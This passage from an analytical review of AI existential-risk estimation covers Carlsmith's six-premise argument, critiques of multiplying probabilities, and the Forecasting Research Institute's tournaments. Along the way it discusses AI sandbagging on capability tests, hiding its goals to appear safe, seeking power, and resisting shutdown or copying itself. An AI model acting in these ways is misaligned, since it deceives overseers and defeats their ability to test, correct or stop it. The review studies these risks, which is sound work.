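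Most current models still assume that their inputs are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these connections properly takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs to consider rises from 10 with 5 inputs to 45 with 10 inputs. The workshop therefore gave some support to simpler models. When data are poor, extra detail adds assumptions that nobody can check, even though it makes a model look more realistic.

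Coverage is also incomplete. SaferAI modelled nine of the 560 combinations of attacker, target and method that its categories allow. Participants thought many current models may effectively give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can help someone compare safeguards, but it can't show that an AI is safe enough to release. Murray and colleagues acknowledge another reason SaferAI's estimates could be too low. The ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so they can miss rare attacks that are far worse.

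Above all, nobody has been able to check the models against actual outcomes, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, reports of damage vary widely and usually don't record whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, analysts will also find it harder to establish what would have happened without it.

Workshop participants discussed some partial substitutes. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones change the answer, although a stable answer may still be wrong. They can also build several models with different assumptions. If two models put yearly damage at $100 million and $1 billion, a government can't rely on either figure, but it can still learn something if the same safeguard ranks first in both. Using language models as experts raises a particular worry, because they resemble the systems whose danger they are estimating.

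Experiments offer a stronger check on individual steps. Uplift studies compare the performance of novices who have access to an AI with that of novices who don't. Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions before such studies begin, which would let others score them. One of their models also implies that once AI can do nearly everything in BountyBench, another hacking benchmark, real ransomware attacks per criminal group will increase substantially, enough for security companies to notice. If no increase appeared, that would count against the model, but analysts would still have to work out how much of any increase AI had caused.

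These checks are hardest to apply to loss of control, the disaster that Barrett and Baum modelled. Cyber analysts can use MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attackers' techniques, but loss of control has no equivalent catalogue, no past cases, and no comparable non-AI risk to use as a baseline. An AI might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. Murray and colleagues point out that this would make every model that uses the test results underestimate the risk at the same time, and they expect the probability of sandbagging to outweigh any other input. Sandbagging is also a form of Bostrom's treacherous turn, so an estimate of how well people could contain a deceptive AI may depend on tests that the AI has a reason to fail.

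## Multiplying the steps of an argument: Ord, Carlsmith and their critics, 2020–2025

Barrett and Baum published their fault tree without probabilities, but two philosophers used their own judgement to assign probabilities to shorter arguments. The best-known result is Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice* (2020), of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years.

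That estimate has only two steps, a 1 in 2 chance that highly capable AI arrives and an implied 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if it does. Ord gave no separate numbers for the events between arrival and catastrophe, so a reader who thinks 1 in 5 is far too high or too low can't tell from his numbers where they disagree with him.

Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had published Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided the whole argument into six premises and gave each a probability. He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

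Carlsmith considered only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He relied on the idea that power would be useful to AI systems with very different goals, which is known as instrumental convergence. A capable AI that wanted to stay in control would work against the people trying to stop it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the effort.

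### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI with three properties. It outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans. And it understands the world well enough to see what it would gain from power over people. He calls such AI "APS systems", for advanced, planning and strategically aware. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but isn't strategically aware, because it models nothing beyond the board.

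Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| | Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
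| 4 | Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise was his own forecast of AI progress, based partly on Cotra's model and on surveys of experts. He could imagine choosing a somewhat lower figure, but thought anything below 10% would be strangely confident.

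For the second premise, he thought that many valuable tasks would require, or at least benefit from, planning and an understanding of the world. Developers might also produce these abilities unintentionally as they made AI more sophisticated. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that companies automate most work with collections of specialised systems that don't plan in this way.

Carlsmith found the third premise harder to judge. Developers select AI systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding what goals the systems acquire. That makes it difficult to build an AI that would never seek power. But a developer only needs one that won't seek power in the situations it meets, and can make this easier by limiting its abilities and monitoring it. A dangerous system must also look good enough for somebody to use. It could do so by hiding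 its goals, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour that people would be looking for. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many of the other problems.

The fourth probability is higher because it assumes the third premise is true, so people are already building systems that are tempting and dangerous. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first as warnings, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar loss. But some of the many developers are careless, and the careful ones would feel pressure to keep up.

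On the fifth premise, Carlsmith saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human control, especially if AI improves slowly enough for people to react. But a world that had already suffered that much damage would have handled the danger badly, so he gave the premise 40%. He said he hadn't thought much about the sixth premise. It could be false if, for example, highly intelligent minds tend to develop good goals by themselves, as Goertzel had suggested. Carlsmith thought the idea that they would recognise some objective moral truth was a bad reason to expect this.

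He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the six premises. He also warned that his estimate was unstable. It varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and it ranged from about 1% with low values for every premise to about 40% with high values.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Small changes to them would be enough, since raising each of the first five by a seventh (from 65% to 74%, for example, or from 40% to 46%) roughly doubles the product.

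Dividing Carlsmith's original 5.1% by his 65% gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if APS systems become possible by 2070, compared with Ord's 20%. Some of that gap comes from the deadlines. If APS systems first become possible in 2065, Carlsmith's estimate includes only catastrophes that happen within the next five years.

### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article about a computer model of Carlsmith's argument, gives 9.15% as the median of the reviewers' overall probabilities, which varied enormously. Some reviewers have no overall probability because they were reluctant to divide the problem into steps.

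Eli Lifland, a reviewer who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the total at 30%, six times Carlsmith's figure. He gave the first and last premises the same probabilities as Carlsmith. Most of the difference came from the third and fifth premises, where he roughly doubled Carlsmith's probabilities.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a comparison with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited them. They answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform before giving their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

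| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Lifland | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 30% | 0.2% |

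The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. They gave the last three a combined probability of 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The fifth premise alone accounts for a factor of eight in that roughly fiftyfold difference. Both sides thought there was a substantial chance that people would have reason to build dangerous AI and find it hard to make safe. They disagreed about whether a very expensive disaster would turn into a permanent loss of control.

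The sixth premise is partly a moral question. A person can expect AI to take power permanently and still think the future could go well for humanity or whatever comes after it. Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters on this. But they still disagree without the sixth premise, since the first five multiply to 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the forecasters.

The superforecasters' median probability that all six premises were true was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. As the surveys showed, the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians, so this gap doesn't mean that any individual was inconsistent. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half their probability that APS systems would be possible by then. The definitions differ enough for both figures to be coherent, but Carlsmith doubted that this explains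 so large a gap. If AGI arrived by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. The later deadline and the assumption that AGI arrives both make that figure higher than their 1%.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. Most of the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their track records on questions with such distant deadlines. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that he had to lower his estimate a little, because higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his view.

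### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics thought the structure of Carlsmith's argument made his number too low. Yudkowsky had named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster commits it by splitting an outcome into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, multiplying them and concluding that the outcome is very unlikely. Forecasters can easily make this mistake while trying to avoid the conjunction fallacy, because the usual remedy for an over-detailed story is to count its steps.

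Carlsmith discussed three ways this could happen. The first is that people find it difficult to imagine that all the earlier premises are true. The fourth premise, that there will be a trillion-dollar AI disaster, is about a world in which companies have strong incentives to build APS systems and dangerous ones are much easier to make than safe ones. Someone who thinks about today's world instead might put the chance at 20%. Using that figure rather than 65% would cut Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 1.6%.

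People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If six premises each deserve 95%, their product is 74%, but a forecaster who never goes above 80% gets 26%. The result therefore depends partly on how many premises an author chooses to use. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar ground to Carlsmith's report but treats an AI's awareness of being an AI, and of whether it is still in training, as a separate precondition. If Carlsmith had added this as a seventh premise at 80% and left the others unchanged, his total would have fallen to 4.1%. If his other probabilities already allowed for that awareness, he would have counted the same doubt twice.

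Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power. So if the six probabilities are right, their product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith accepted this, but said he would feel much less worried if he learned that one of the premises was false.

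He had several replies to the broader criticism. Estimating the conclusion directly, or using very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen. A bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and some outcomes really do depend on many conditions. He also tried a three-premise version of the argument:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 4.6%

Here 35% is the chance that alignment is much harder, without assuming strong incentives, and 20% is the chance that catastrophe follows. The result is close to the original, but this is a weak test because Carlsmith already knew his first answer and admitted he had got used to thinking in terms of six premises.

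A small survey suggests how large the bias might be. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 contest, Bates asked 42 readers of blogs and forums that discuss AI risk how likely they thought each of a similar series of premises was, assuming AGI is invented. Their average answers multiplied to 18.7%, while their direct estimates of the risk of catastrophe averaged 23.2%. Among the 14 who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

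The direct estimates were about a quarter to a third higher than those made by multiplying the steps. Splitting the question may have lowered the multiplied estimates, or the conjunction fallacy may have raised the direct ones. Respondents may also have adjusted their direct estimates to fit their earlier answers, which would hide some of the effect. Even so, a bias of this size couldn't explain why one person says 5% and another says 90%.

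### Soares and Lifland on survival

Nate Soares of MIRI, another reviewer, objected that Carlsmith had multiplied the wrong things. In his view, survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. It might require developers to find a way to align AI, every leading company to use it, tests to catch the remaining failures, governments to stop careless developers, and all of this to last.

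If five conditions each have an 80% chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is 33%. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 67% if survival requires all five, and 33% if catastrophe does. A forecaster who is comfortable saying "80%" can reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they list the conditions for survival or for catastrophe.

The two kinds of list are logically compatible. If catastrophe requires six conditions, the failure of any one is enough for survival. Carlsmith's appendix also states his premises in this positive form, with a 35% chance that APS systems aren't possible by 2070, a 20% chance that incentives to build them are weak if they are possible, and so on. With consistent probabilities, this gives a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe he describes. Soares objects to more than the wording of the premises, because he doesn't think one failed condition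 would be enough for survival. For example, if one company builds a safe AI, that may not protect anyone from a dangerous one built by the next company.

Lifland made a related argument using board games. Experienced players often aim for a position from which they will probably win, instead of just trying to avoid losing. He suggested asking how likely people are to reach a position in which nobody will ever use an AI that could disempower humanity. For example, the major developers might agree to slow down, while safe AI systems watch for dangerous ones and researchers use the extra time to solve alignment.

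This makes it harder to overlook the number of developers. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of never releasing a dangerous system. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one fails. Someone who thinks about only one typical developer would see a 5% chance of failure. The developers' chances probably aren't independent, because the developers use similar methods and follow the same laws, which would lower the 64%.

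Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would be too broad for his report, because it would have to cover people misusing well-aligned AI, disappointing but survivable futures, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody uses such systems, and that the report could have emphasised this more. Lifland accepted that a forecaster could leave out the dangers unrelated to AI, but thought it was still important to work out which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

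The objection is strongest against the fourth and fifth premises, where the number of developers and the number of years both matter. It is weaker against the first two, because if APS systems turn out to be impossible or useless, people won't need to win a long series of struggles against them.

### When it helps to split the question

The main benefit of Carlsmith's method is that it helps researchers find where they disagree. The superforecasters' answers to his premises show that their 1% differs from his 5% mainly because of different views about how a costly AI failure might spread and what people could do to stop it, rather than about when AI will arrive. Researchers who want to settle the disagreement can concentrate on those two questions.

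Readers can also replace individual probabilities when the evidence changes. Someone who considers the first two premises certain but accepts Carlsmith's original figures for the rest gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. With Ord's two-step estimate, a reader who becomes certain that AI will arrive can raise 10% to 20%, but has no separate probabilities to adjust for new evidence about alignment or how people would respond.

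Forecasters of political events often split questions into steps too. People tend to overestimate the chance of a dramatic event, such as a war, after something that could lead to it, such as a border clash. Asking about each step in between usually lowers the estimate. But political forecasters rarely need as many as six steps, and they can check their methods against past events.

Decomposition works best when each step has separate evidence and people can realistically imagine the earlier steps having happened, and it works badly when many routes lead to the outcome or the steps are vaguely defined. Two people could disagree about Carlsmith's third premise just because they mean different things by "much harder". Forecasters can guard against such problems by also estimating the conclusion directly and looking for the reason if the two answers differ. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters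 to make this comparison in its survey.

### When the inputs are uncertain

Carlsmith multiplied a single probability for each step, but people are often very unsure what those probabilities should be. Suppose an argument has three steps, and a forecaster thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is then 50%. If the three uncertainties are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations of probabilities.

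| Number of steps at 90% | Combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 of 8 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 of 8 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 of 8 | 0.1% |

The mean of the products is 12.5%, the same as 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5. But four of the eight combinations give a risk of 0.9% or less and the other four give 8.1% or more, so the median lies between those two figures. Only one combination gives a risk above 10%, and it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the mean.

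Now suppose the probabilities of the three steps move together, with an equal chance that all are 90% or all are 10%. Their product is then either 72.9% or 0.1%, with a mean of 36.5%. Each step still averages 50%, but the risk is almost three times the 12.5% found by multiplying those averages. The probabilities could easily move together for AI, since a single fact, such as how readily AI systems learn to deceive people, could affect whether developers notice a problem, whether they release the system and whether anyone can stop it.

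Similar reasoning applies to arguments that list humanity's defences. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) comments on a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that treats the ways humanity might survive AI as layers of protection, all of which must fail before disaster. Someone with no idea whether each layer will hold might give each a 50% chance. If there are four independent layers, the chance that all fail is then about 6%. Grossi argues that the relationships between the layers make disaster more likely than such a person might first estimate. Grossi also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, and sees philosophical limits to any model that multiplies the failure probabilities of successive layers.

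### "Dissolving" the risk

Bates entered the essay in a 2022 contest that invited people to change the FTX Future Fund's views on AI. The fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 15% if AGI is developed, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans. Bates, who posted the essay online under the name Froolow, argued that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%.

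Bates borrowed the method from a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why people have seen no sign of aliens. If estimates of how often planets form, life begins and so on are uncertain by many powers of ten, there can be a large chance that the galaxy contains no other civilisations, even when multiplying the average estimates suggests that it contains many. The high average comes from a few combinations of values in which civilisations are extremely common.

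For AI, Bates drew one survey respondent's answer at random for each premise and multiplied the answers together. Across 5,000 repetitions, just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, far below the 18.7% that comes from multiplying the average answers.

A low estimate for one step has a large effect because later estimates can't raise the product. Five steps at 60% give 7.8%. Changing one of them to 10% gives 1.3%, and adding a sixth step that is certain leaves the product at 1.3%. Bates thought that people who consider only the average for each step miss this, and suggested that funders prepare separate plans for low-risk and high-risk worlds.

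Most of the difference between 18.7% and 1.6% comes from the kind of average Bates chose. To get 1.6%, Bates converted each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds and converted the result back to a probability. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that a person deciding whether to bet needs the ordinary average, which the commenter gave as 9.65% for Bates's simulation.

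To see why, suppose your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. If you play many such bets, you will win about 25% of them. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you gain an average of $5 per bet. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, which makes the same bet appear to lose an average of $11. Anyone using it would turn down a good bet, and could likewise reject a worthwhile action to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

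Defenders of the geometric mean answered that it often works well for combining forecasts from equally skilled people. Bates agreed there were reasonable arguments for both averages but said the distribution mattered more than either. Still, the headline estimate is about 2% or about 10% depending on the average, and a fund with money to spend will eventually need to know which figure to use.

Drawing the answers independently shouldn't change the arithmetic mean of their product, so the simulation should have averaged about 18.7%. Its actual mean of 9.65% suggests that the two calculations also differed in some other way.

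The commenter also questioned what a "low-risk world" is. Any 10% risk can be described as an even chance of 19% or 1%, or as a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. These descriptions can all be true of the same risk, yet they suggest different plans. A planner should split the risk according to facts that the plan can't change, and ask how much the plan would help in each case. Bates split it according to which survey answers came up. The spread of those answers measures how much people disagree, but it doesn't show that the risk has been fixed at one of those levels.

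Bates acknowledged that the method fails if the inputs are correlated. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think that people couldn't stop a misaligned AI. Taking one answer from this person and the next from an optimist produces a combination that neither believes. As the three-step example shows, mixing answers this way can greatly reduce the average risk and hide the highest and lowest estimates.

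The result also depends on the six-premise structure being right. Bates merged the six premises into four, which made very low risks less common but hardly changed the geometric mean. The structure still assumed that only one AGI would ever matter, which is close to Lifland's complaint about Carlsmith. Another critic thought allowing for mistakes in the structure would raise the estimate. Ord's formula for argument error supports this if the starting point is 1.6%. A 20% chance that the structure is wrong, with a 15% risk if it is, brings the total to 4.3%.

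### The Analytica model

A group called Modelling Transformative AI Risk turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model using Analytica, a program that displays calculations as diagrams. Users enter their own probability for each premise and see how the product changes at each stage. They can also load the reviewers' answers, combine them with their own and choose how much weight to give each person.

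The developers had noticed that one AI expert might say 15% where another says 80%, a gap that would be very unusual between two weather forecasters. They therefore fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each question and calculated how uncertain the total was. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the result shows that about 10% of experts put the risk above 17% and about 5% put it above 27%. Those percentages come from a smooth curve rather than a count of experts. Bates had found only ten reviews with probabilities, so each reviewer is 10% of the group, and Lifland's estimate of 30% is above both levels.

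The Analytica model also includes the outside view. Carlsmith had two outside-view doubts. He thought detailed visions of the future were usually wrong, often for reasons their authors hadn't considered, and he knew that most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it. He had tried to allow for both in his six probabilities, but only "hazily". Users of the model separately estimate the risk based on general considerations, such as the fact that humans gained power over other species largely through intelligence, and then decide how much weight to give this estimate compared with the six premises.

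If the premises give 9.15% and the outside view gives 2%, the weighted average is 7.4% when the premises get three times the weight and 5.6% when the weights are equal. The developers called their treatment of the outside view simplistic and hoped others would improve on it. Showing the adjustment separately lets a critic see how large it is, which is impossible when an author has already mixed it into every premise. But users still have to choose the weights by judgement.

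## Forecasting tournaments and what they scored, 2022–2026

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and the organisers reward the most accurate answers. Superforecasters mostly built their records this way, on political and economic questions that were resolved early. Organisers would have to wait decades to score a forecast about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concluded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly for this reason. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has been looking for substitutes for the missing feedback.

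### Predicting other people's predictions

Reciprocal scoring is one substitute for scoring forecasts against actual outcomes. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organisers can pay out as soon as both groups have answered.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021) use a small game to explain why reciprocal scoring might produce honest work. Suppose the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each answer 0 without any thought, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three give the same answer. If all three say 500 million, none of them gains by changing, but unfortunately the same is true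 if all three say 0.

The lazy solution no longer works if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work. They then have to do the work too, provided they expect careful people to arrive at the same number. The organisers therefore need some participants who care about the truth for its own sake, and the other participants need to know that such people are taking part.

The method also discourages people from using information that the other group may not have. The proposed remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.

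Karger and his co-authors tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose outcomes could be checked. They randomly assigned forecasters to be scored reciprocally, scored against the real outcome, or not scored for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. In a second study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their answers converged on a ranking of the policies that Karger and his co-authors think looks sound in hindsight.

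For AI, the main danger is that reciprocal scoring can reward agreement on a wrong answer. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is really 5% and both groups have settled on 0.5%. A forecaster who has worked out the right figure scores best by predicting 0.5%, whereas under the Brier score she would do best on average by predicting 5%.

Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from other forecasters with strong records. This argument works for questions similar to those on which the forecasters earned their records. It is much less reassuring for AI extinction, where many experts and many superforecasters think the other group is missing something.

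### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, swaps those two numbers, but she also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 her figures allow. Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. The rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

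The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how accurate and active people were. In the four-stage tournament, participants first forecast alone and later worked in teams. The superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments only after months of work. Participants could also win prizes for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

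The organisers used a version of reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and guessed what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and their score depended on the guesses. They could therefore report an unusual belief without losing money, but the score gave them no direct incentive to make their own forecast accurate.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and "extinction" meant that AI reduced the human population to below 5,000.

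| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. For 2050 it is 37 times as high, and for 2030 it is 200 times as high, so the two groups disagree most, in relative terms, about the near future.

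Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a world in which AI permanently takes control but keeps most people alive. That world would count as neither outcome in these forecasts, which makes the experts' 3% look further from Ord's 10% than it is.

The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe. But they considered AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074%. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 extra researchers among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. This is consistent with the superforecasters' low probability for AI, because how much good extra money does depends on more than the size of the risk.

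In the teams' written explanations, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from the effort of hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once. They added that an AI might attack to avoid being switched off, or might use up resources that people need without any wish to harm them.

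The participants also disagreed about whether AI advanced enough to do this would arrive in time. To see how much this mattered, the organisers asked people after the tournament to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world just as profoundly as that would. The table compares these answers with the same people's tournament answers.

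| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, without assuming AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The later questions defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row and six times in the second. Most of the disagreement remains when both sides assume that AGI arrives. Extending the deadline to 2200 narrows the gap further, because the superforecasters' figure triples while the experts' hardly changes.

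### Why the debate changed so little

The experts and superforecasters did not converge, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially moved the other, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for experts to contribute knowledge and superforecasters to contribute skill at prediction, and for the two groups to reach similar forecasts.

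That paper suggests that participants searched for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. It notes that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that they overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate is good evidence that they misjudged their colleagues. The pattern in their forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100.

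There are also more mundane explanations. By the time the two groups met, participants had been forecasting for months, and the organisers no longer required them to post comments. Some were tired, and some thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss a complicated subject. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained to argue their side were an unusual selection.

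The experts were also unusual when they joined the tournament. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI, so a different set of AI specialists might have given a lower median than 3%.

The reciprocal scores at first seemed to offer a way to decide between the groups, because superforecasters scored better than experts and, within each group, people with better scores gave lower risk estimates. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth of their group and 0.24% among the five AI experts in the top fifth of theirs.

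Hadshar gives a good reason not to read too much into this result. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. The superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which helps anyone whose views are close to the majority's. A high score may therefore reflect a typical opinion as much as good judgement.

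### An adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute next ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited a smaller group, 22 people with opposing views of AI risk, and had them talk much more. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters.

The concerned and sceptical groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. Like the tournament's questions, this definition excluded futures in which AI rules over a large surviving population. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said the concerned group started at 25% and the sceptics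 at 0.1%. The institute's report gives final estimates of 20% and 0.12%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates fell from 250 to about 170 after each person had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject.

Part of the gap comes from how extreme the outcome was. When the institute asked about a disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their median for an existential catastrophe. The other side's median was 32%, so the two sides still differed by a factor of 32.

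The first of four possible explanations Karger describes for the disagreement is that the two sides had not understood each other. He rejects it because by the end they could largely follow each other's arguments and still hadn't converged. He also sees no sign that spending 1,000 hours on the exercise would have worked better.

A second possibility was that they expected different things in the next few years, so that events would soon show who was right. The participants looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change someone's mind) that would be settled by 2030. One was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, all without human help. If it did, the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

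They gave it only about a 1% chance, however. Their overall estimate has to equal the average of what they would believe in each case, so if the event doesn't happen, their estimate should fall to

(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) ÷ 0.99 = 0.091%

The sceptics were therefore 99% sure that the answer would lower their estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Another crux, which mattered to the concerned side, was whether two major powers would declare war and fight for at least a year, because such a war might lead governments to rush AI development. Even the best crux would on average close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between the two sides.

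That left two explanations, and Karger thinks there is significant evidence for both. The first is that people disagree about what will happen in the more distant future. The second is that they disagree about how the world works in general, such as how well governments respond to danger. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high probabilities to one kind of catastrophe also tended to give high probabilities to others, which supports the second explanation.

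Although their headline forecasts differed, the two sides gave similar forecasts of AI's capabilities. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned side 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields. They may have imagined quite different machines, but if they meant roughly the same thing, almost none of their disagreement is about whether powerful AI will arrive this century.

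The two sides also gave similar answers about the next thousand years. The concerned side put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Extinction counted as a very bad outcome, and so did a fall of at least half in the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. They gave only a 1% chance to a disaster of roughly that size by 2100, so they seem to expect most of the danger later.

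Whether a sceptic thinks disaster will probably take longer or will never happen matters a lot for deciding what to do. A sceptic who expects it to take longer may still want people to work on safety, but see less urgency.

### Conditional trees

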